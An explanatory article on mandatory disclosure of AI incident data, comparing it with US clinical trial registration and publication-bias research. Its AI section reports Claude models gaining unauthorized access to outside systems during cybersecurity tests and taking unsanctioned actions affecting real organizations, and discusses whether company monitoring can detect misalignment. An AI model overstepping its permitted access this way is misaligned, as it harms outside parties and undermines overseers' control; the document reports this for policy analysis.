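# Mandatory disclosure of AI deployment and incident data

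## Why outsiders cannot check safety claims about deployed AI

Mandatory disclosure of AI deployment and incident data legally requires companies to record how their AI systems behave in use and to give those records, or summaries of them, to the public or an authority. Companies that build AI systems often make claims about how safely the systems behave, and they also hold most of the data that could confirm or refute those claims. Drug makers were once in a similar position with clinical trials, and lawmakers responded by requiring them to register trials publicly and post the results, including unfavorable ones. How much of this approach applies to AI depends on how well it worked in medicine and on what there is to disclose about an AI system in use.

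### What would test a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system causes harm, or acts against its operator's limits, no more often than a given level or less often than an alternative. Examples are "Our coding assistant deletes files without permission in fewer than one session in a million" and "This chatbot gives dangerous medical advice less often than last year's version". Both claims are about frequency, so a list of incidents alone cannot settle them.

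An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set, though laws define the term differently. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) tries to send a customer list to a stranger, and a filter stops the message. Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents are counted, measured in miles for a car, sessions for a chatbot, or hours for an agent. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure.

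Outsiders cannot compare companies' incident rates from incident counts alone; they also need to know how much each product was used. Suppose one company reports 12 incidents in 3 million sessions and a rival reports 30 in 60 million. The rival has more incidents but an eighth of the incident rate, 0.5 per million sessions compared with 4.

Even those rates include only incidents that somebody noticed. If the true rate is *r* and a company detects a share *d* of its incidents, the rate it can report is *d* × *r*. Say the first company reads its logs closely and catches 80% of incidents, while the rival waits for customers to complain and catches 10%. Then the first company actually had 15 incidents in 3 million sessions, the rival had 300 in 60 million, and both true rates are 5 per million. An outsider who does not know *d* cannot tell a safe product from a poorly monitored one. A rule that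 required only counts would also reward companies for not looking for incidents.

In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

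An incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is less than 0.01 per million. Neither figure is wrong. The smaller set held cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, and the larger one included training environments, other kinds of tests and much else. But a company that chooses its denominator after the fact could change its reported rate by a factor of more than two thousand.

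### Tests before release and records of use

Testing a model before release has advantages because the tester chooses the tasks, knows how many runs there were and can read every one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. That rate is not an estimate of what happens to customers, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

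Sample size also limits what outsiders can check. If a test of *n* runs produces no incidents, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence. Forty-three runs without an incident would rule out only rates above roughly 7%. Supporting a claim of "fewer than one in a million" takes about 3 million such runs, with every incident detected. Few laboratory tests come near that number, though popular products exceed it in ordinary use.

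Systems also change between the laboratory and the customer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's output varies with the prompt and the setting, and that a product adds search tools, filters and other software that may be absent when researchers evaluate the model alone. Many businesses build their own products on a model through an API (a programming interface), where the safeguards in the developer's own app may be missing. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well those businesses replace them.

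A safety assessment that is accurate on release day could also be out of date some weeks later, because the AI may change while in use. Mallen argues in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that an AI that starts out with largely benign motivations can develop widespread dangerous ones during deployment.

Records of use are the only direct evidence of whether a deployed AI system is as safe as claimed, though they are messier than test results. Users are not assigned to products at random, so a tool popular with hospitals will show different harms from one popular with students, regardless of either tool's quality. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares AI to social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically and policymakers were largely unaware of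 them until crises forced a reaction.

### Who holds the records

To find out how much research deals with AI in use, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half the papers. They then used a language model to identify the papers about safety or reliability, which left 1,178, and to sort these into eight categories, including alignment, testing and post-deployment risks. Corporate research was concentrated in alignment and testing, and most of it dealt with models before release.

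A separate keyword search covered high-stakes topics in deployment, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. It matched 67 of 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI, or 4%, counting a paper with half its authors at a company as half a paper. Only six corporate papers dealt with behavioural matters such as persuasion and flattery, and none with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots.

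The 4% figure is rough. Its denominator is all corporate work on generative AI, most of which was not about safety, and the search for medical papers used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed papers without those words. The sample also ends in March 2025, before companies published the long risk reports and incident analyses of 2026, so the share may have changed since. The share for universities was only 6%. They have no products to protect, so commercial caution cannot explain their low share, though a lack of data might.

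Strauss and colleagues' list of data that only the companies hold is probably less outdated. It consists of logs of how models respond to users, reports of safety incidents, the datasets and algorithms used in fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), and internal metrics of safety and reliability. Logs would show how much a model is used and incident reports would show how many incidents were recorded, which together would give an incident rate. Internal metrics might show how well the company detected incidents. Outside researchers can sometimes get access through academic partnerships, but these typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication.

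Strauss and colleagues call the secrecy "an economically rational response" to lawsuits and competition. Detailed logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, so publishing them can give a company's opponents evidence to use in court. Users' privacy is a separate obstacle, so the proposal has tiers. Verified academics would get capped samples, accredited auditors would get deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

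Disclosing harm data would cost companies less than it might seem. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, wanted AI companies to report, for each category of harm, how they define and detect it, how often it occurred, and what they did about it. They pointed out that companies could estimate frequencies from a small sample of interactions, with software doing most of the sorting and experts judging the hard cases. This works for common harms, since a random sample of 10,000 sessions can estimate a 1% harm rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. For a harm that occurs once in a million sessions, the same sample would almost certainly contain no cases, so a company would have to search its whole record.

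### How selection makes chance look like evidence

Whoever holds the full record also chooses which part of it to publish. Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding or altering others because of what they show. It is called publication bias when a whole study goes unpublished because its results are unwelcome. Outcome switching is subtler. For example, a company might say in advance that it will judge a filter by how many harmful answers get through, find no improvement, and then report a fall in user complaints as the main result.

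Nobody needs to falsify anything for this to mislead. Take a safeguard that does nothing, and suppose a company tests it 20 times, each time with a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that a useless safeguard appears to work in one test out of 20. The chance that all 20 tests correctly show no effect is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one apparent success is the remainder:

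1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a company runs 20 independent tests of a useless safeguard, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to succeed. The company can then publish only a successful test without saying anything false. A reader who knew about the other 19 would not be impressed, since a useless safeguard produces one success in 20 on average. Readers who know the number of tests can correct for it by requiring a false-positive rate of 0.25% in each, which brings the chance of any false success back to about 5%, but they cannot do this if the company doesn't disclose the number.

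The 64% figure is for independent tests. Twenty measures from a single test tend to rise and fall together, so switching among them produces false successes less than 64% of the time, but usually still more than 5%.

### The case of Anthropic's risk report

Evaluators with access to unpublished information offer a rare view of how much that information can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report* (2026) on the catastrophic risks of its models, both those used by customers and those used inside the company. The report bases its assessment of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment "is likely to be mitigated", a claim that relies on how well the company monitors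 its own systems.

METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of any confidence in safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

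A member of the public who read the redacted report just as carefully would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, with no way to discover the error. This single case cannot show that withheld evidence is usually unfavourable. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their own review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they saw Anthropic's description of its monitoring but not the underlying logs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

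Giving evaluators more access has not let readers see more of the evidence. Anthropic shared extensive internal data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, and METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still had to take the conclusions largely on trust.

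Anthropic's public report said that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version acknowledged the true figure might exceed 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This example concerns research speed, not incident rates, but it shows how a company can publish a defensible statement while leaving its doubts in the unpublished version.

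Evaluators also depend on companies agreeing to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to join the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at AI agents at work inside AI companies. The report would not have covered a company that declined.

### Existing remedies

More data would not settle every safety claim. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that what companies now say about the risk of losing control of AI is too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators as well. Requiring companies to register claims in advance would make claims about everyday harms less vague, because a company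 would have to name a measure and a unit of exposure. It would help less with claims about catastrophes, because nobody can test whether a catastrophe is unlikely by waiting to count catastrophes. The evidence that can be counted consists of near misses and smaller incidents, and people dispute how these relate to catastrophes.

Regulators and researchers have so far tried three ways of obtaining such privately held records. In medicine, those running a trial declare its main measure in a public registry before the results exist, then post the results there afterwards. For AI, researchers and volunteers maintain voluntary databases of incidents, most of which the press has already reported. For vehicles, the law requires companies to report crashes to a regulator, which decides what the public sees.

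## What the US trial registry requires and how it is enforced

ClinicalTrials.gov is the US registry of medical studies. The National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), launched it in 2000 to help people with serious or life-threatening diseases find trials of experimental drugs. By July 2024 it held more than 500,000 studies (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*).

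Scandals over withheld results gave the registry a second purpose. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes a $2.5 million lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2004 over its suppression of trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Merck and Pfizer later faced criticism for withholding evidence that a class of painkillers that included Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease.

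Medical journals acted before Congress did. From July 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit leading journals, would consider a trial for publication only if researchers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling participants. *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of American academic organizations, lists this condition alongside later legal requirements. Researchers who wanted to publish in these journals had a strong reason to comply. But the editors did not require anyone to post results, and a company content to leave an unfavourable trial unpublished lost nothing by ignoring the registration condition.

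Congress closed part of that gap with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), which made registration and results posting mandatory for many trials of drugs and medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces both requirements. A rule that took effect on 18 January 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and extended results posting to products the FDA had not approved. In February 2020 a federal court extended the results requirement to trials completed between 2007 and 2017, as *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes, though trials from that period remain exempt if the product was never approved.

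### One trial through the registry

The Canadian drug company Duchesnay ran a trial in pregnant adolescents of Diclegis, a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. The FDA believes that the law covers this trial and requires the company to report its results.

King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains which trials are covered. Researchers must have assigned the treatment and compared its effects with other human data, which can be just each participant's condition before treatment. The trial must be past phase 1, the stage of small early studies that mainly test safety. It must also have a link to the United States, such as an American site, an FDA permit to test the product, or a product made there and exported for the study.

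These conditions exclude most registered studies. The law does not cover observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments, phase 1 drug trials or feasibility studies of devices. Califf and colleagues, writing as FDA officials, cite a preliminary agency analysis in which fewer than 15% of registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to be covered. NIH imposes the same deadlines on all the trials it funds, but as a grant condition that the FDA has no power to enforce.

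The law places the duties on a "responsible party", usually the company or university that sponsors the trial. That party must register the trial within 21 days after the first participant enrols. This is more lenient than the journal editors' condition, but few trials could produce meaningful results in three weeks.

The entry must declare the trial's primary and secondary outcomes, with the specific measure and time point for each. For a nausea drug, the sponsor would have to specify, for example, the change in a particular nausea score after two weeks, rather than just "improvement in nausea". Sponsors can still edit the entry while the trial runs, but the registry displays every change under a link called "History of Changes", so anyone who compares the versions can detect a switched outcome.

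Sponsors must post results within a year of the primary completion date, which is when researchers examine or treat the last participant to measure the primary outcome. This deadline applies even if the sponsor stopped the trial early. The results must include figures for the primary and secondary outcomes and basic information about the participants. They must also include tables of deaths from any cause, all serious adverse events, and other adverse events that occurred in at least 5% of participants.

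Staff at the National Library of Medicine review each submission for completeness, errors and inconsistencies, but they do not audit the underlying patient data. Sponsors then have 15 days to correct registration details and 25 days to correct results, according to the protocol for *Non-invasive Auricular Vagus nerve stimulation for Subarachnoid Hemorrhage (NAVSaH)*, an American trial subject to the rule.

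Duchesnay's trial seems to have stalled just before this review. In a March 2026 letter, the FDA acknowledged that the company had entered results in the submission system as recently as June 2022. But Duchesnay had never completed the process, and the agency does not count a partial entry as a submission.

Sponsors can also lawfully delay reporting results. A company that is still seeking approval for a product, or for a new use of one, can certify this before the deadline and postpone results for up to two years from the certification. Its results can therefore appear as late as about three years after the trial's completion. If the FDA approves the product sooner, the company has 30 days to submit them. Sponsors can also ask for more time for "good cause", such as a natural disaster or the risk that early disclosure would bias data that researchers are still collecting. Full waivers require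 extraordinary circumstances and a justification based on public health or national security.

### How many trials report results

The registry has no public field that marks which trials the law covers, so every compliance rate depends on a method for identifying them. In one of the first attempts, Law and colleagues (2011) found that only 12% of completed studies reported results within a year and that researchers registered 39% of trials late.

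*Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) used an algorithm to select trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were highly likely to be covered. It looked for results posted up to September 2013. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined the first trials due to report results under the 2017 rule. It used monthly downloads of the whole registry from March 2018 to September 2019, and calculated from the public fields which trials were overdue.

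Their university, Oxford, still runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* (Bennett Institute), the public tracker built on this method. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) quotes the tracker's figures for April 2025. The most recent estimate comes from an internal analysis that the FDA (2026) described in a press release, which found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to be covered.

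| Source | Trials due to report | Results within a year | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327, ended 2008–2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209, due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| Oxford tracker, April 2025 | 25,691 | not separated | 78% |
| FDA analysis, 2026 | number not disclosed | not disclosed | 70.4% |

Reporting has improved since the early years, but the rows are not strictly comparable. The 13.4% figure makes lawbreaking look more common than it was, because many sponsors could lawfully delay reporting. When Anderson and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they estimated that 45% of the industry-funded trials did not have to report results. Malički and colleagues describe the tracker's 78% as the share of trials that reported within a year, but it probably includes late reports, which the tracker lists under a separate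 status.

The FDA's lower figure does not show that compliance fell after 2025, because the agency has not disclosed which years it examined. King & Spalding treat the little over 3,000 trials behind the FDA's 2026 reminders as the 29.6% without results. If that is right, the agency analysed only about 10,000 trials, fewer than half the number on the Oxford tracker.

Many sponsors that report results do so late, often by months. DeVito and colleagues found a median of 424 days between primary completion and submission, 59 days over the limit. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covered 300 completed trials of drugs already on the market. By July 2018, 204 had posted results, at a median of 16 months after completion. For the other 96, a median of 35 months had passed since completion, so doctors were prescribing these drugs without evidence that had existed for years.

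The law may not be the only cause of the improvement. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* followed 12,240 cancer trials, whether or not the law covered them, and counted journal articles as well as registry entries. The share with results within two years rose from 5.1% for trials completed in or before 2007 to 39.1% for those completed in 2017. Journal publication, which FDAAA does not require, also rose over that period.

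### Companies, universities and Europe

Drug companies report trial results more reliably than universities do, even though they have more money at stake in a bad result. Law and colleagues found that industry-funded trials were more than three times as likely to have their results reported as NIH-funded trials. In the DeVito study, the odds of compliance were about three times as high for industry trials as for trials run by universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. Califf and colleagues say that both groups are improving but academic sponsors still lag.

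Administrative capacity probably explains much of this gap. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of compliance were nearly 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, attribute most failures to missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility and sponsors that no longer exist. The poor record of universities supports this account, although Wicks and Clissold are lawyers in a practice that advises companies on FDA rules and might be expected to be charitable. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, was harsher in the agency's 2026 press release, accusing companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Both accounts can be true of different sponsors, and compliance rates alone cannot show whether the missing results are worse than the posted ones.

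The law's narrow coverage also lets a university comply almost perfectly and still leave many trials unreported. Malički and colleagues traced 1,091 trials affiliated with seven California universities and completed between 2014 and 2017. They searched the registry and looked by hand for articles, conference abstracts and posters. Five years after completion, 19% of the trials had no results in any of these places. But the law required results from only 92 of the 1,091, and only two of those were overdue trials for which one of the universities was responsible. The study of thirty UK universities found that, in October 2020, only four of their 1,468 overdue trials without results on ClinicalTrials.gov were subject to the American law.

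The European Union also requires results within 12 months, or within six months for trials in children (*Exploring the publication gap in pediatric randomized clinical trials*). Its newer clinical trials regulation adds a summary for the general public. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials that were due. Commercial sponsors had reported 68.1% of their trials and non-commercial sponsors 11.0%. DeVito and colleagues found a higher overall rate, 63.8%, in the United States about a year later, though the two registers cover different sets of trials. Companies did much better than universities in both places, so the academic lag is not unique to American law or FDA enforcement.

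### Warnings without fines

When the FDA suspects a violation, it generally begins with a "pre-notice", a letter asking the sponsor to check its records and submit any missing information required by law. After 30 days, the agency reviews the case again. If it determines that the sponsor has broken the law, it must issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days to correct the violation. The agency can then seek a fine.

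The statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues beyond the 30 days after a formal notice. Both amounts rise with inflation. At the statutory rates, a sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a year could owe about $3.36 million, which is serious for a small biotechnology company or a university department but trivial for a large drug maker. The FDA can also seek an injunction or criminal prosecution, and the government can withhold grants.

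The FDA has rarely gone beyond the first letter. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), another law firm's guide, counts 232 pre-notices since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines as of April 2026. In July the agency's public list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, still had eight entries and an empty penalties column.

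The FDA sent its first formal notice to Acceleron Pharma, for a trial completed in June 2017. The results were due in June 2018, but the FDA did not send a pre-notice until July 2020. Acceleron ignored it, and the formal notice followed in April 2021, almost three years after the deadline. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) reports that the agency sent pre-notices in 2013 and 2014, then largely stopped until 2020.

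The FDA's letters seem to work. Ramachandran and colleagues, whose study Craven describes, obtained 58 pre-notices through a freedom of information request, 57 of which concerned missing trial information. Sponsors supplied it after a median of 22 days. The study had no comparison group, and the FDA may have picked sponsors that were easy to reach, but it is unlikely that so many sponsors were about to submit long-overdue data anyway. The larger weakness in enforcement is that the FDA sends letters to so few sponsors.

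Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, issue more formal notices and fine sponsors that still refused to comply. The FDA (2024) rejected all three requests. It argued that no software can reliably identify covered trials, so staff must read confidential documents for each one, which takes resources from other inspections. To impose a fine, the agency must also prove the violation, in a process that can include a hearing before an administrative judge, an appeal within the health department and another in federal court. The FDA said its aim was voluntary compliance and described pre-notices as "very effective".

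These costs are a stronger argument against fines than against letters. A pre-notice letter only has to identify an apparent violation, and the sponsor can reply that the law does not cover its trial. The FDA also pointed to more than 430 inspections since 2017 that had found few violations. But it does not inspect a random sample of sponsors, and the Oxford tracker already showed thousands of overdue trials.

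The campaigners won one concession in December 2023, when the FDA published all its earlier pre-notices and promised to add new ones every quarter. Until then, a sponsor that received a pre-notice could expect it to stay private unless somebody filed a freedom of information request. Outsiders had long been able to see which trials were missing results, because registration makes a trial's expected completion date public before anyone knows its results.

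### The 2026 reminders

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, connected with more than 3,000 trials. Some had apparently submitted no results, while others may have submitted them without completing the library's quality review. The agency called the messages "an extra step" before it considered regulatory action. They did not count as pre-notices, and the press release gave no deadline for recipients to act.

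The FDA contacted more sponsors and researchers in a single day than nine times the number of pre-notices it had sent in 13 years. It wrote to everyone who appeared to be overdue, without first confirming that they were. This takes less work than checking each case, but it is also a weaker threat, because recipients who know the agency's record have little reason to expect a fine.

Makary had left the FDA by June, as Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) indicates, but the agency kept writing to sponsors. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported on 25 November that the FDA had sent noncompliance letters in October to Addex, a biotechnology company, and to Duchesnay. The report does not make clear whether these were formal notices, but a formal notice would be the next step for Duchesnay, which had received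 its pre-notice in March. If they were, the total has risen to at least ten, and Duchesnay's 30 days to correct the violation would have run out by the end of November, after which the FDA could seek its first fine.

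## Whether the mandates reduced selective reporting in medicine

To measure selective reporting, researchers need a list of every trial with its original results to compare with the journal articles that followed. Compliance rates do not measure whether the published evidence has become less biased.

The FDA has a list of the trials run on each approved drug. A company that wants to sell a new drug must give the FDA the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials, the medium-sized and large studies that test whether the drug works. The FDA also receives the protocols before the trials begin, so it would notice if the company left out a trial or changed its main measure. When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its reviewers' assessments.

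### Antidepressants before the law

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used these files to check what journals had published about 12 antidepressants. The FDA had approved the drugs between 1987 and 2004, based on 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Its reviewers considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of these.

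The other 36 trials had negative or questionable results. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made the result look positive, and three were published in articles that did not. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared successful, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The published articles also exaggerated the drugs' average benefit over placebo by 32%.

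The study could not establish whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Other evidence suggests that researchers and sponsors were responsible. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) describes a follow-up of studies approved by American ethics boards, in which journals had rejected only six of 124 unpublished studies. In surveys, researchers said their main reasons for not submitting papers were negative results and a lack of interest, time or money. A legal duty on sponsors therefore seems aimed at the right people.

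### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The manufacturers had run 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA judged 15 of them positive. All 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their real results, compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. Six were never published, and the remaining two appeared only in a pooled analysis that made them look positive.

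Journals also exaggerated the benefit less for the newer drugs. Turner and colleagues measured benefit as the difference between drug and placebo, divided by the normal variation between patients. For the older drugs, this was 0.41 in journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, an exaggeration of 32%. For the newer ones, it was 0.29 and 0.24, an exaggeration of about 21%. The exaggeration vanished when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but this is a lenient test because the agency approves the doses that did well in trials.

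All of the improvement came from the two newest drugs. Journals accurately reported all five negative trials of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, both approved in 2013. They accurately reported only two of the ten negative trials of desvenlafaxine (approved in 2008) and vilazodone (approved in 2011), which is not much better than the record of the 1990s.

Registration separates the published negative trials from the unpublished ones almost as neatly. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for seven of the 15 negative trials, and six of those seven were unpublished. All eight with a registry number were published, although two appeared in the misleading pooled analysis. Registration may not explain the difference, because five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, and a few decisions about that one drug could account for most of the pattern. Causation could also run the other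 way. Leading journals have refused unregistered trials since 2005, so a company that did not intend to publish a trial had less reason to register it.

### Trials before and after the law

Approval dates are a crude guide to which trials the law covered, because a drug approved in 2011 may rest on trials that ended years earlier. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, sorted trials by their own dates instead. They examined 142 trials supporting the approval of 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions between 2005 and 2014. The law covered 41 of these trials, and the other 101 were too early to be covered.

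Of the 101 earlier trials, sponsors had registered 65 and posted results for ten. They had done both for all 41 later trials. That is well above the general compliance rate, probably because a company with a drug under FDA review has unusually strong reasons to comply.

All the positive trials were published, both before and after the law. The FDA considered 29 of the earlier trials negative or equivocal. Ten of these were not published, and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. Only six of the later trials were negative or equivocal. All six were published, one with a misleading interpretation.

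The same research group had already studied 183 trials behind heart disease and diabetes drugs that the FDA approved in the same ten years. The table compares how often trials that the FDA did not consider positive went unpublished or were reported too favourably.

| Drugs | Earlier trials | Later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants (older and newer drugs) | 33 of 37 (89%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Neurological and psychiatric drugs (before and after the law) | 17 of 29 (59%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
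| Heart and diabetes drugs (before and after the law) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

The first row uses the 2022 count of older antidepressant trials, which has one more non-positive trial than the 2008 study. The first two rows overlap because three of the four newer antidepressants are among the 37 drugs in the Zou study.

All three comparisons point the same way, but the later columns contain very few trials. A Fisher exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide such small counts at least this unevenly. Zou and colleagues did not report this test for 17 of 29 against 1 of 6, but the two-sided result is p = 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

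Zou and colleagues reported a significant fall in bias (p = 0.01), but their method relies on approximations that work poorly with six trials. Because all six were published, the method produced a confidence interval of exactly 1 to 1 for publication alone, which wrongly implies that every such trial is certain to be published. If the chance of publication had stayed at its pre-law level of 19 in 29, all six later trials would still have been published about 8% of the time.

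The heart and diabetes figures are statistically stronger. The same Fisher test on 23 of 25 against 2 of 7 gives p = 0.002. However, three drugs accounted for the vast majority of the earlier failures, so the 25 trials represent far fewer than 25 separate decisions. In one trial of pramlintide, a diabetes drug and one of the three, the maker had specified in advance that it would measure blood sugar at 52 weeks. The drug failed to lower it on that measure, but the journal article reported success at 13 weeks.

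None of these studies covers drugs that the FDA rejected or that companies abandoned, whose results are likely to be the most unwelcome. They also cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes in the same years, including the journals' registration rule, the lawsuits over paroxetine and the embarrassment caused by the 2008 study. Turner and colleagues think that policy changes played a major role in the improvement, but they accept that much of it might have happened anyway.

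### The fall in positive results from large heart trials

Registration may also affect trials that would have been published anyway, because it makes outcome switching easier to detect. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this effect in trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. It examined drug and dietary supplement trials that cost more than $500,000 a year, because nearly all trials of that size get published.

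Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. The registry opened in 2000, and the researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin attribute the higher success rate before 2000 to researchers' freedom to measure many outcomes and present the most successful as the main result. The later trials offer some support for this, since 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, the success rate might have been similar to the earlier rate. This doesn't show that earlier researchers chose their main results this way, though seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a primary outcome.

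Tougher comparisons do not explain the difference in results, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Industry influence does not explain it either. Companies gave money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed results in the other direction.

A change in what researchers measured does not explain the fall either. About half of the earlier trials measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival. Only about four of the later ones did. But on a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, the success rate also fell from seven of 14 to one of 21 among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

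The possibility that medicine had already found the best treatments is harder to dismiss. David Gordon, a director in the institute's cardiovascular division, told Scientific American that the early trials "may have been the proverbial low-hanging fruit", since death rates from heart disease were much higher in the 1970s. Kaplan and Irvin reply that the later trials mostly tested treatments with earlier evidence of success, all of them FDA-approved. But they concede that better routine care had made it harder for new treatments to show an additional benefit. The institute had also become more involved in running trials. Researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials themselves, whereas nearly 80% of the later ones ran under agreements that gave the institute a direct role.

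The dates also weaken the case that registration caused the change. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun before the registry existed, and two of them were published in 2000, the year it opened. Their researchers registered them before publication, but probably after most of the data had come in for some trials. Registering that late could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes after the final analysis, but it is a much weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols. The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to be chance, and registration is one of several plausible causes.

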